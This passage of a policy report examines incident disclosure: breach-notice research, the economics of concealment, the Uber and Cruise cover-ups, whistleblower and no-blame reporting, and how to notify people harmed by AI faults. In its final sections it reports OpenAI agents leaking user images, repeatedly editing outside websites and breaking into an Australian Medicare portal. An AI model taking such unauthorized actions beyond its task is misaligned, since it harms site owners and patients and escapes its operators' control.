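*Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu, 2026) pooled six national surveys covering 41,091 victims of identity theft between 2008 and 2021. The average cost per victim has fallen since 2016, which the researchers attribute to chip cards and better fraud detection. They explain that linking a breach to later fraud is hard because companies that send notices rarely track what happens to recipients, and anonymous surveys can't trace a theft back to a particular breach.

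Simply comparing people who received a notice with people who didn't would be misleading. Alkarmi and colleagues cite US government research in which victims of identity theft were twice as likely as other people to have received a breach notice in the past year, presumably because a breach can lead to both the notice and the theft. Recipients also differ from non-recipients in other ways. In RAND's survey, 65% of the highest earners remembered getting a notice, compared with 19% of the lowest.

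### Notice fatigue

People who receive many warnings may start to ignore them, which researchers call notice fatigue. Americans receive many breach notices. In RAND's 2015 survey, 26% remembered receiving one in the previous year. In the Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report*, 80% of 1,040 people surveyed had received one in the previous year, and nearly 40% had received three to five. Consumers' Checkbook's *Don't Ignore All Those Data Breach Notices Companies Send You* (2026) reports that these respondents said the constant stream was making them anxious, fearful and frustrated.

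It is less clear that fatigue changes what people do. Romanosky and colleagues suggest that fatigue could explain why the laws' effect faded, but they did not test this. In the study by Mayer and colleagues, people expressed fatigue in only 5% of responses, and those who did were mostly tired of the breaches themselves, which they thought inevitable.

The GDPR's high-risk threshold is meant to prevent notification fatigue. Mayer and colleagues would instead have companies notify people about every breach, because even courts struggle to judge which ones are risky. This would alert people whose risk the company had underestimated, but it would also mean more letters about forgotten accounts.

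The number of notices probably matters less than whether they are worth reading. Someone who throws away a fifth vague letter from a website may still open one from the hospital that treated her. For AI incidents, the greater danger is routine notices about trivial faults. If a bank wrote to every applicant whenever it corrected its lending software, few would spot the letter telling them they had been refused a loan by mistake.

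Even a single notice can burden the person who receives it. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026), a paper on research ethics, points out that learning of a breach can cause severe emotional distress. It advises researchers to weigh the benefit of telling people against the stress it causes them and the time it takes. This is a good reason to word a notice carefully and leave out risks that don't apply to the recipient, but a weaker reason to withhold one when the recipient could still prevent serious harm.

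### What a useful notice contains

Zou and colleagues recommend short sentences, little jargon and help choosing which action to take first. A notice about the faulty scans could fit on one page. The hospital may not know whether the software missed a tumour in a patient's scan, but it can tell her that the faulty version read the scan on 12 March and that no doctor has checked it since. It can then give her an appointment for a second reading and a number to call. The history of the software can go on a website.

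The notice should also make clear who was at fault. When Mayer and colleagues asked people why a breach had exposed their email address, 53% blamed their own email habits, and only 14% correctly named an outside cause, such as the breached organisation or hackers. Someone refused a loan because of faulty software may likewise assume that her finances were the problem and never think of appealing.

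A carefully written notice can still end up in a spam folder. Mayer and colleagues suggest that companies send notices through several channels and confirm that they arrived. If an AI system misses a tumour, the hospital should telephone any patient who doesn't reply to the notice.

Better still, the sender can take the protective step itself. Some companies automatically reset the passwords of customers whose login details have leaked, which protects even those who never open the email. A hospital could have a radiologist reread every affected scan, and a lender could reconsider every affected application, before asking the people concerned to do anything. The hospital or lender would still need to tell them the result.

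### How far this applies to AI incidents

In data breach letters, organizations mostly ask people to guard against a crime that may never happen. What affected people can do after an AI incident varies much more.

| Person affected | What they can do | What a news story would probably leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Someone whose data a thief has copied | Freeze their credit and change passwords | Whether the thief has their data, and which data |
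| Someone wrongly refused a loan | Appeal, or correct the record | Whether the fault affected their application, and the deadline for appealing |
| A patient whose scan the software misread | Have a doctor re-examine the scan | Whether the faulty version read their scan |
| A bereaved family in Tumbler Ridge | Nothing that would reduce the harm | Answers to the family's own questions |

Patients would probably respond to a notice more readily than the breach studies suggest. Ignoring a breach letter is often reasonable, since most recipients don't expect to become victims and card companies usually refund fraudulent charges, but no one can undo a delay in treating cancer. A second scan is also a single, familiar step, while the typical breach letter offers eight unfamiliar ones.

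Someone appealing a loan refusal may have to gather documents, meet a deadline and argue with the institution that made the mistake, so many people would probably give up even after a clear notice. A notice will help them more if the lender has to reconsider the decision without being asked.

Some people who receive a notice can do very little about it. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) makes this point about personal data that is difficult to change, and one of RAND's respondents said they had taken no action "because medical information was hacked". Similarly, a woman whose face appears in a deepfake can ask websites to remove the video, but once strangers have copied it, she can't get every copy back.

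The faults that Zou and colleagues found would also appear in notices about AI incidents, because a company that fears a lawsuit has the same reasons to hedge about what went wrong. The company may have even more to hedge about with AI, since its engineers may not yet understand the failure.

### Notice owed as respect

All these studies judge notices mainly by whether people protect themselves, which is the right test for a notice meant to help people act. If patients ignored letters about misread scans, the hospital should phone them or find some other way to get the scans checked.

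People can also be owed a notice out of respect, because it concerns something done to them or to someone they loved, as with the families in Tumbler Ridge. Low response rates to breach letters don't weaken the families' claim to be told, since no one expects them to use the notice to protect themselves.

The breach studies give only hints about what people want from such a notice. RAND asked recipients how they would feel about various company responses. Immediate notice would have highly satisfied 63%, and respondents valued it more than money for their inconvenience. An apology on its own was among the least satisfying options. One person wrote, "Just be honest and inform me exactly what happened." In the study by Mayer and colleagues, one participant was upset that a company had hidden a breach from everyone for three months.

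These people had lost data, and most of them also had a practical reason to want early notice, so their answers are weak evidence of what bereaved people want. They do suggest that Sam Altman's letter to Tumbler Ridge, which apologised without explaining the reviewers' decision, offered what people tend to value least. Researchers could test this more directly by asking bereaved families how they learned the facts, whether they would have preferred to hear them another way, and what they still want to know.

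A company should also limit what it sends, out of respect for the relatives. Some may not want to read what a killer wrote to a chatbot, and a long letter that arrives without warning gives them no choice. The company could first tell them what information it has and ask whether they want to hear it, from whom and in how much detail. They would need someone who knows the facts and can answer their questions, whereas a list of eight recommended actions would be useless to them.

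## Whether disclosure makes companies safer or more secretive

State laws requiring companies to notify people of data breaches may have reduced identity theft partly because companies improved their security to avoid sending notices. If so, a disclosure law can protect even people who never read a notice. But a company can also avoid sending notices by hiding the breach, and the temptation to do so grows as disclosure becomes more damaging.

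### What silence saves

Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company an amount D, in compensation, legal fees and lost customers. If the company conceals the incident and nobody finds out, it pays nothing. If somebody does find out, it pays D after all, plus an extra penalty S for the concealment. When the probability of discovery is p, concealment costs the company p × (D + S) on average. A company that counts only money will disclose if D is smaller than that, which means if

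p > D / (D + S)

Suppose disclosing an incident costs a company $10 million, and being caught hiding it costs the same $10 million plus a penalty. If the penalty is $1 million, disclosure is cheaper on average only when the chance of discovery exceeds about 91%. If the penalty is $90 million, disclosure is cheaper whenever that chance exceeds 10%.

The penalty for concealment also affects how much a company will spend on preventing incidents. Suppose the chance of discovery is 20%. If the penalty is $1 million, the company conceals, and an incident costs it $2.2 million on average, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing one. If the penalty is $90 million, the company discloses, and an incident costs it $10 million. The penalty can therefore make a company both more open and more careful, even if the company never pays it.

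The harm may grow while a company hides an incident, which makes being found out more expensive. A company about to raise money may gain from even a few weeks' silence. Some managers will disclose because they think it right, and others will worry more about their own jobs than about the company's finances. The prospect of an expensive disclosure also gives a company a reason not to look for incidents, because it can't conceal one it doesn't know about.

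Most of the fines in the American AI laws are too small to change this calculation much.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Chance of discovery above which disclosure is cheaper, if D is $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 91% |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 91% |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | 77% |
| FRONTIER Act (bill only), for a report 30 days late | $30 million | 25% |
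| EU AI Act, for a general-purpose model whose provider has a turnover of $10 billion | $300 million | 3% |

New York's legislature originally passed a maximum fine of $10 million for a first violation, which would have lowered the threshold to 50%. The three state laws set no fine for smaller frontier developers that fail to report, so S is zero for them and, by this calculation, they never gain from disclosing.

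The table is unfair to the state laws because they require only a confidential report, which should cost much less than a public disclosure. If the report costs $500,000 in lawyers' and engineers' time, a $1 million fine makes reporting cheaper whenever the chance of discovery exceeds 33%. This supports keeping reports confidential, but the company also has to allow for the chance that its report reaches an attorney general who sues.

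### What publicity does to conduct

Investors punish companies for bad news. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value, after allowing for normal market movements, on the day in June 1989 when the EPA first released their self-reported emissions in the Toxics Release Inventory. Newspapers and magazines were more likely to write about companies that had reported more pollution. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

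The most convincing evidence that publicity changes conduct comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, adopted a common rule that its regional offices would issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. OSHA did not announce the cutoff to employers. A factory with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first was likely to appear in the local newspaper. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this difference to isolate the effect of publicity.

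Johnson looked mainly at other nearby workplaces in the same industry. Violations fell by 73% within about three miles of the company named in the press release, and Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports smaller effects up to 31 miles away. Injuries also fell. A single press release improved compliance as much as 210 extra inspections would have. That comparison is less certain than the fall in violations, because an earlier draft, Johnson (2017), put the number at 40 or more. Even so, the effect is very large for one press release. A former head of OSHA told Johnson that, according to company lawyers, their clients feared the press release more than the fine.

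The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) notes that workplaces improved in areas with strong unions but not in areas with weak ones, probably because organised workers could use the bad publicity to demand safer conditions. Bad publicity also had a larger effect where local newspapers were robust, according to Johnson's 2022 slides.

If public shame makes companies safer, that is a reason to name them when disclosing AI incidents. The anonymised summaries that California, New York and Illinois will publish can't shame anyone. But people harmed by a developer's AI agents may lack the leverage that a union has over an employer. The developer's customers and engineers have more leverage than those people, but they may not care about damage to a stranger's website.

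### Where the facts appear

Publishing facts in a new place can change how companies behave even when the facts are already public. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission include their safety records in their financial reports, even though the government's mine safety agency already published those records on its website. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared mines whose owners had to report their records this way with mines whose owners did not, in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*.

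Safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary of the study. Productivity fell by 0.9%, which suggests that the owners slowed down or spent money to make the mines safer. They seem to have done so because of investors. When an owner reported an especially serious danger in a securities filing as well as on the agency's website, mutual funds cut their holdings by more than twice as much as when it appeared only on the website.

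Securities filings influenced mine owners, but the public learns very little about AI incidents from such filings. This is probably because Dodd-Frank lists the safety events a mine owner must report, while companies decide for themselves which AI risks are material to investors.

Water suppliers appear to have committed fewer violations when they had to mail reports of them to customers. Since 1999, American community water systems have had to produce a yearly report for customers that lists any violations of drinking water standards. Systems serving at least 10,000 people had to mail it to every household. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, followed 517 systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that mailing reduced violations by 30–44%, and the more serious health violations by 40–57%.

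Bennear and Olmstead point out in their summary that the suppliers already had to report violations to the state, so this improvement apparently came from telling customers as well. Customers could hardly switch suppliers, so Bennear and Olmstead thought the suppliers were probably responding to political pressure, or expecting it.

A national study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022), has since weakened the case for mailing. It examined 46,900 water systems between 1990 and 2001. Systems serving 501 to 9,999 people only had to make the report public, for example in a local newspaper, and the smallest only had to provide it on request. At each size threshold, Baker and colleagues matched systems above it with similar ones below it and compared how violations changed in the two groups.

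The basic duty to publish reduced health violations by about 33%, and the effect lasted for at least the four years studied. Mailing made no clear further difference, since the main comparison showed no additional reduction and one model showed only a small one. However, in one version of the analysis, the estimated effect of publishing disappeared when systems serving more than 10,000 people were excluded.

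Baker and colleagues also doubt the political explanation. Suppliers improved about as much whatever the income, race or politics of the counties they served, which would be odd if the suppliers were reacting to angry customers. The researchers think it more likely that compiling the reports led managers to fix problems. If so, an AI developer might learn something from having to write an incident report, whoever reads it.

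The water studies suggest that publishing a report can improve a supplier's conduct and that mailing a copy to every household adds little. The argument for writing to patients about misread scans therefore has to rest mainly on how the letters help patients. But these studies can't show how a hospital would behave if it had to write to each patient it had harmed, because a yearly water report sends every household the same information, while each letter would be about one patient's scan.

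### When companies supply the figures

In the OSHA study, government inspectors found the violations, so an employer couldn't avoid publicity by staying quiet. Inspectors also issue the citations that Christensen and colleagues counted. By contrast, a developer that has to report its own incidents supplies the information that will embarrass it.

Chemical plants also report their own emissions, and some of their figures look wrong. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the emissions that plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory with readings from the EPA's air monitors. Plants reported large falls in emissions, but the monitors did not always record similar falls in pollution.

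De Marchi and Hamilton also looked at the first digits of the numbers. In many natural collections of figures, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, a pattern called Benford's law. Invented numbers often don't follow it. The monitor readings broadly did, but the plants' figures for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that their estimates of these two heavily regulated chemicals were inaccurate. The test can't distinguish lying from careless guessing. The lead figures may have become more accurate later, as Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) report in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*.

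The water data have similar problems. Baker and colleagues cite a government audit which estimated that states correctly passed on only 76% of health violations to the EPA. They also cite earlier work by Bennear and others, which found water systems timing or choosing their samples to avoid detecting a violation. If mandatory reports led more suppliers to do this, some of the apparent improvement in water quality would not be real. Baker and colleagues could not test for this because they would have needed paper records from tens of thousands of systems.

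A fall in reported AI incidents would be even harder to interpret than a fall in reported pollution, because outsiders can't measure incidents independently the way they can measure pollution with an air monitor. An auditor with access to the developer's logs could do some of that checking.

### Uber's "research" agreement

*USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), a federal appeals court opinion, describes how the ride-hailing company Uber hid a data breach in 2016 from its customers, its drivers and the federal agency that was already investigating its security.

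The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating Uber after a hacker stole data about the company's drivers in 2014. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, testified to the commission about how Uber encrypted data. Hackers then broke in by much the same route and downloaded unencrypted files. The files contained records on about 57 million users and 600,000 driver's licence numbers, according to prosecutors quoted by Fortune (2022). Sullivan's team knew that the news would "play very badly" given what Uber had told the commission.

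Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally pays security researchers for reporting flaws. In return, they agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as research. According to prosecutors, Sullivan told his staff to say outside the security group that "this investigation does not exist".

The breach stayed secret for more than a year. Sullivan gave Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a false account of it. When Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, he fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach publicly.

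In 2018 Uber agreed to pay $148 million to the 50 states and Washington, DC. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, which led the coalition, said the settlement was over Uber's failure to report the breach promptly. Insurance Journal (2018) compares it with the $18.5 million multistate settlement that the retailer Target paid the year before over a breach affecting 41 million people. The two cases differ in many ways, but if Target's payment is roughly what Uber would have paid had it reported the breach openly, concealment added about $130 million, and silence made financial sense only if the chance of discovery was below one in eight.

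But individuals at Uber made that decision, and their interests could differ from the company's. Sullivan had personally vouched for Uber's security to the FTC, so disclosure threatened him in a way it did not threaten shareholders. A fine on the company might not have deterred him. A jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing the hackers' crime, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation, according to *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* (Dissent, 2025). The appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

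Executives at AI companies should not read the case as creating a general duty to disclose. Sullivan hid the breach while the FTC was investigating Uber, and the company had to answer the agency's formal inquiries. The crime of concealing a felony also requires an underlying felony, which in this case was the hackers' break-in. A hospital that hid a month of misread scans would have no hacker to protect and might not be under investigation. The non-disclosure agreement shows why AI laws should define a reportable incident by what happened. Otherwise, a company could avoid reporting a break-in by calling it research.

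### Cruise lets the video speak

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, told regulators about a crash within a day but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car failed to detect that she was underneath and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

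Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how it had handled the disclosure. The firm interviewed 88 people and examined more than 200,000 documents, according to Cruise. It found that on 3 October Cruise had tried to show regulators and other officials a 45-second video of the whole event, but a poor internet connection sometimes prevented them from seeing it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, because the company preferred to let the "video speak for itself", Fortune (2024) reports. Cruise was fixated on blaming the human driver at the time, and it gave the media a shorter video that left out the dragging.

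Quinn Emanuel did not find evidence that Cruise's staff had meant to mislead officials in those meetings. The firm's independence is open to question, since Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that both Cruise and General Motors were its clients and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Cruise later admitted to the worse act of sending the federal road safety regulator a written report that omitted the dragging. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company intended to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation.

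Cruise paid $500,000 to resolve the criminal charge. The road safety regulator had already fined it $1.5 million, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024), and California's utilities commission added $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The three payments totaled just over $2.1 million.

Losing permission to operate hurt Cruise far more than being fined. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks after the crash, and Cruise then stopped operating everywhere. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive resigned in November and that the company laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff, in December. The crash itself must have caused some of this damage. Still, a regulator that can withdraw a licence has much more power over a company than one that can fine it $1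 million, and the offices that will receive AI incident reports in California, New York and Illinois do not issue licences.

A heavy penalty against one company may not make the rest of its corporate group candid. General Motors forfeited $900 million in 2015 after admitting that it had failed to disclose a deadly defect to drivers and its regulator, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. In 2023, a General Motors subsidiary filed a false report with the same regulator.

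The Uber and Cruise cases are publicly known because both companies failed to keep their secrets. Nobody can count the companies that kept theirs, so these cases can't show how often concealment succeeds.

### Employees who know

If a developer covers up an incident inside its own systems, an employee is the person most likely to expose it. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated the Tumbler Ridge account. If each of twelve people has an independent 5% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Colleagues' decisions are not really independent, because they hear the same warnings from the same lawyers, but secrets do get harder to keep as more people share them.

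California's SB 53 is meant to raise those odds. It protects any employee who tells the authorities about a critical safety incident that they have reasonable cause to believe the company has not reported. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this also gives a company that has filed its report a reason to tell its staff, because otherwise one of them may contact the attorney general unnecessarily.

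Large developers must also give certain safety staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. Each month the company must update the person who raised a concern, and each quarter it must inform its board. Sullivan withheld information from Uber's general counsel, and a channel that reaches the board makes such concealment harder.

SB 53's whistleblower protection has large gaps. It doesn't cover contractors, who often do safety testing. It covers reports to the authorities and to responsible people inside the company, but not to journalists, although unnamed employees told Reuters what OpenAI's staff had known about DseWiki. The labour commissioner can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of the law, though the employee can also sue for damages. A legislature that wanted employees to speak up would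 at least make the two penalties equal.

### Protection from blame

A legislature can also encourage disclosure by protecting people who report. Peter Nørbjerg (2003), of the Danish air traffic control company Naviair, describes a 2001 Danish law that kept air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected controllers from punishment for honest mistakes. In the law's first year, Naviair received 980 reports, compared with 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft passing too close to each other rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50.

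Danish controllers filed 65 times as many reports because they were disclosing incidents they had previously kept to themselves, and probably also because the law had widened what counted as reportable. Flying had not become 65 times more dangerous. The law made it less risky for controllers to report an incident, and it also allowed them to be punished for failing to report one.

Unlike an air traffic controller who makes a mistake, an AI company has lawyers, shareholders and time to consider its options, and it may profit from the carelessness that caused the incident. It makes more sense to protect the engineer who reports a fault and leave the company liable for the harm. An engineer who expects to lose her job over a misconfigured test environment may never tell her manager about it, and then the company cannot report it.

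Openness also makes an organisation's record look worse. Edmondson (1996) found that hospital units with better nurse managers recorded more drug errors, apparently because nurses there felt safe admitting them. By the same logic, the 19 incidents on OpenAI's page in October do not show that its models behave worse than those of a developer that has published two. A regulator that ranked developers by their number of reports would encourage them to report less.

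### Hospitals that admitted their errors

Hospitals long assumed that admitting a mistake would bring lawsuits. In 2001, the University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about errors, apologising and offering compensation where it was at fault, while defending care it thought reasonable. In the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared claims before and after the full programme began.

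| Outcome at Michigan | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

The health system's liability costs fell too. But the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the programme.

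Kachalia and colleagues (2018), in *Health Affairs*, later compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted similar programmes with a group of peer hospitals. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four relative to their peers, and none did worse. In a separate Massachusetts study, Mello and colleagues (2017) found that only 5% of the events handled this way led to a claim or lawsuit.

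Disclosure could, however, lead to more lawsuits. Most patients injured by medical care never sue, often because they don't know that anyone made a mistake. Studdert and colleagues (2007) modelled what would happen if hospitals told them, and concluded that litigation would very probably increase. Hospitals that have tried it have not seen an increase. But they chose to take part and offered money along with an apology, so their results may not carry over to a company that sends only a notice because the law requires it.

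AI developers may have more to fear from disclosure than hospitals do. A surgeon's error usually injures one patient, who has met the surgeon and may accept an apology. A fault in lending software can harm thousands of people who have never heard of the developer, and a lawyer can combine their claims in a class action. Michigan's approach would probably work best for a deployer such as a hospital or an employer, which knows the people it has harmed and can settle with them one at a time.

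### Would an incident database feed lawsuits?

The same dispute has begun over a proposed national AI incident database. Adam Thierer worries that reports could lead to lawsuits, and told Bloomberg Government that this would make the proposal unlikely to be adopted. Caroline Jeanmarie, whose group proposed the database, expects it to reduce companies' legal risk.

Each of them may be right about different companies. A developer that reads about a rival's fault in the database and repairs its own product has a good defence, but one that does nothing has given the plaintiff proof that it knew. Pustozerova and colleagues note that reports may also help to settle who is liable, and this could favour either side. A careful deployer, for instance, could show that the fault lay in the developer's model.

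Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good official statistics, the public will blame the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible. This gives careful developers a reason to want a compulsory database. A company that discloses alone looks worse than its silent rivals, but when every company has to report, readers can compare their records. Several developers disclosed their own incidents within weeks of OpenAI's admission in July. This would make sense if disclosing second hurts a company less than disclosing first, though the developers may also have only then started looking for incidents.

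Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk of reporting without taking away anyone's right to sue. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, but victims can prove the same facts with other evidence. An AI law could treat a developer's report to a regulator the same way. The developer or the regulator would still need to tell victims what had happened, because those with the best claims might otherwise never know they had them.

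## Whether the people affected by an AI incident can be identified

Even a company that wants to tell its victims what happened may not know who they are. Suppose a hospital group uses an AI tool to sort family doctors' referrals into urgent and routine. On day 1, a software update makes the tool mark some urgent referrals as routine. The group finds the fault on day 20, by which time the tool has sorted 40,000 referrals and wrongly marked 1,200 of them as routine. Three of the affected patients are already seriously ill because they waited too long for an appointment.

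The group can list all 40,000 patients in an afternoon because it has a record for each. To find the 1,200 who received wrong decisions, someone has to work out which decisions were wrong. To say that the fault harmed three of them, a doctor has to judge how they would have fared with an earlier appointment. A law that requires notice to "the people affected" could mean the 40,000, the 1,200 or the three, so it needs to specify which.

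### Who has the contact details

Many incidents leave no list as good as the hospital group's.

| People affected | Example | Who can contact them | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known customers | Chatbot users whose images leaked | The developer | The account holder may not be the person in the image |
| People in a deployer's records | The 1,200 patients | The hospital group | The group has to learn of the fault and work out whose referrals it changed |
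| Owners of systems an AI agent entered | The moderator of DseWiki | The developer, once it has traced the site | A web address doesn't show who should get the message |
| A town | Tumbler Ridge | Local officials, doctors, schools and newspapers | Nobody has a complete list, and nobody speaks for everyone |
| The public at large | People defrauded with a cloned voice | Nobody | Only publication can reach them |

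Customers should be the easiest to reach, but the person harmed is not always a customer. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026), in *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, report that OpenAI declined to say whether real people could be identified from the 53 user images its agents had leaked. If a user had uploaded a photograph of a friend, OpenAI might have the user's email address but would not have the friend's.

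To identify affected system owners, the developer starts with its agents' logs, which show the sites the agents visited. OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations by early October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Some sites belong to one person, such as a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, which agents edited close to 30 times between May and July (Fortune, 2026).

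The owner of a site may not be the only person who needs to be notified. Fortune also reports that agents requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, which wrote somebody's access key into a public log. Vanderbilt is easy to contact, but it probably can't tell whose key it was, so a notice to the key's owner would have to go through whoever issued it.

### A message to the wrong inbox

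Even a large, well-known organisation can miss a notice. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Agency staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily sweep of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email.

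The email's wording may have contributed to the delay. *Here's the Email You Get When an OpenAI Model Hacks Your Organization* (Landymore, 2026) reproduces the email, which began by notifying the agency of "a security vulnerability". It was an admission that an AI agent had already exploited a flaw, but someone sorting through tips could easily have taken it for a researcher's report of one. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, so there may have been no patients to tell. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better.

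A sender can prevent most of this by saying in the first line that its system broke in, and by phoning if nobody replies within a day. The European Commission's draft guidance on the AI Act has a similar safeguard for when a developer doesn't reply to a deployer. According to the law firm Freshfields, a deployer that finds a serious incident must tell the developer within 24 hours. If the developer doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over its duties, including reporting the incident.

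### From developer to deployer to patient

In the hospital example, the developer knows which hospitals installed the faulty update but doesn't know the patients' names. This is usually appropriate, because a software supplier rarely needs them. If the developer discovers the fault first, it has to tell the hospital group, which can tell the patients. If the group discovers it first, as in this example, it can start calling patients at once, but it should also tell the developer, because other hospitals may be running the same version.

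More companies may be involved. A small company might have built the referral tool on a large developer's model and sold it through a supplier of hospital software. If the fault lay in the model and each of the three companies spent a week checking the facts with its engineers and lawyers before warning the next, the hospital would hear after three weeks. Each company should therefore pass on a short warning at once and send the details later.

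Whether the group can identify the 1,200 depends on its records. The activity logs that Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep for investigators would also help find victims. If the group knows what the tool read and how it ranked each referral, it can run all 40,000 through a corrected version and see which ones change from routine to urgent. The corrected version will make mistakes too, but it gives doctors a shortlist within hours.

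Without those records, clinicians would have to reread every referral. At three minutes each, that would take 2,000 hours, or ten days for 25 clinicians working eight hours a day.

### Which duties the fault would trigger

The table shows how each legal model would apply to the referral fault if the group learned about both the fault and the three injuries on day 20.

| Legal model | Does it apply? | Who would hear, and by when |
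|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois AI laws | No. The fault is not one of the four kinds of critical safety incident | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Only after the high-risk rules take effect, and not for injuries caused by a medical device | The developer by day 21 and the market surveillance authority by day 35 |
| EU medical device rules | Yes, if the tool counts as a device | The device authority by about day 31; hospitals, through a safety notice |
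| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | No. Nobody breached the security of the data | Nobody |
| English duty of candour | Yes | The three patients or their families, and others the delay could seriously harm, as soon as reasonably practicable |
| A law modelled on chemical right-to-know | No such law exists for AI | Health officials by telephone on day 20; the public in a written account soon afterwards |
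| Coordinated disclosure with a 90-day limit | Voluntary, and designed for security flaws | The developer on day 20; the public by day 110 |

The laws written for AI help these patients the least. Three injuries are far below the 50 casualties that the American laws treat as catastrophic, and the tool sorted badly but did not escape control or deceive its developer. The result would have been the same if a patient had died.

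The 15-day reporting limit in the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) may not apply, because software that helps to decide how soon a patient sees a specialist may well be a medical device. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, explains that for such devices the AI Act requires a report only for breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law already covers injuries. The Act could still require a report if the tool had mostly downgraded patients from one ethnic group.

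Of the laws in force, only the English duty of candour requires anyone to speak to the patients. The US Veterans Health Administration has similar rules for its own hospital patients. Its *Disclosure of Adverse Events to Patients* (2008) covers events that have caused harm or could do so in the foreseeable future, so it would extend to many of the 1,200. A later directive, described by the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general (VA OIG), requires hospital leaders to inform patients formally about an event that has caused death or serious injury or can reasonably be expected to, so it would cover the three seriously ill patients.

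The veterans' hospitals also have a separate procedure for events that involve large numbers of patients. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, a journal article summarised in Infection Control Today, found that hospitals' disclosure policies seldom cover such events and called the veterans' policy "a notable exception". An AI tool makes these events more likely, because one update can change thousands of decisions before anyone notices.

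### Writing to all 40,000

If the group can't identify the 1,200 and writes to all 40,000 patients, 97% of the letters will go to people whose referrals the tool sorted correctly. Many of them will worry for nothing. If one in ten recipients calls and each call takes five minutes, staff will spend about 330 hours answering, and a patient who urgently needs an appointment may not get through.

The veterans' hospitals have a numerical guide for such decisions. According to Fierce Healthcare, it favours disclosure when at least one patient in 10,000 can expect health effects that need treatment or would cause serious illness if left untreated. Three patients out of 1,200 is 25 in 10,000, far above the threshold, while three out of 40,000 is 0.75 in 10,000, just below it.

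The guide would therefore favour telling patients if the group had kept good records, and might not if it had lost them, even though the fault and the injuries were the same. A hospital should consider the number of people it could protect as well as the rate. It should also remember that the three are only the patients whose harm was known by day 20. Fierce Healthcare reports that researchers were similarly cautious. They thought the threshold might be given too much weight and that hospitals may have to disclose before they know how far the harm extends.

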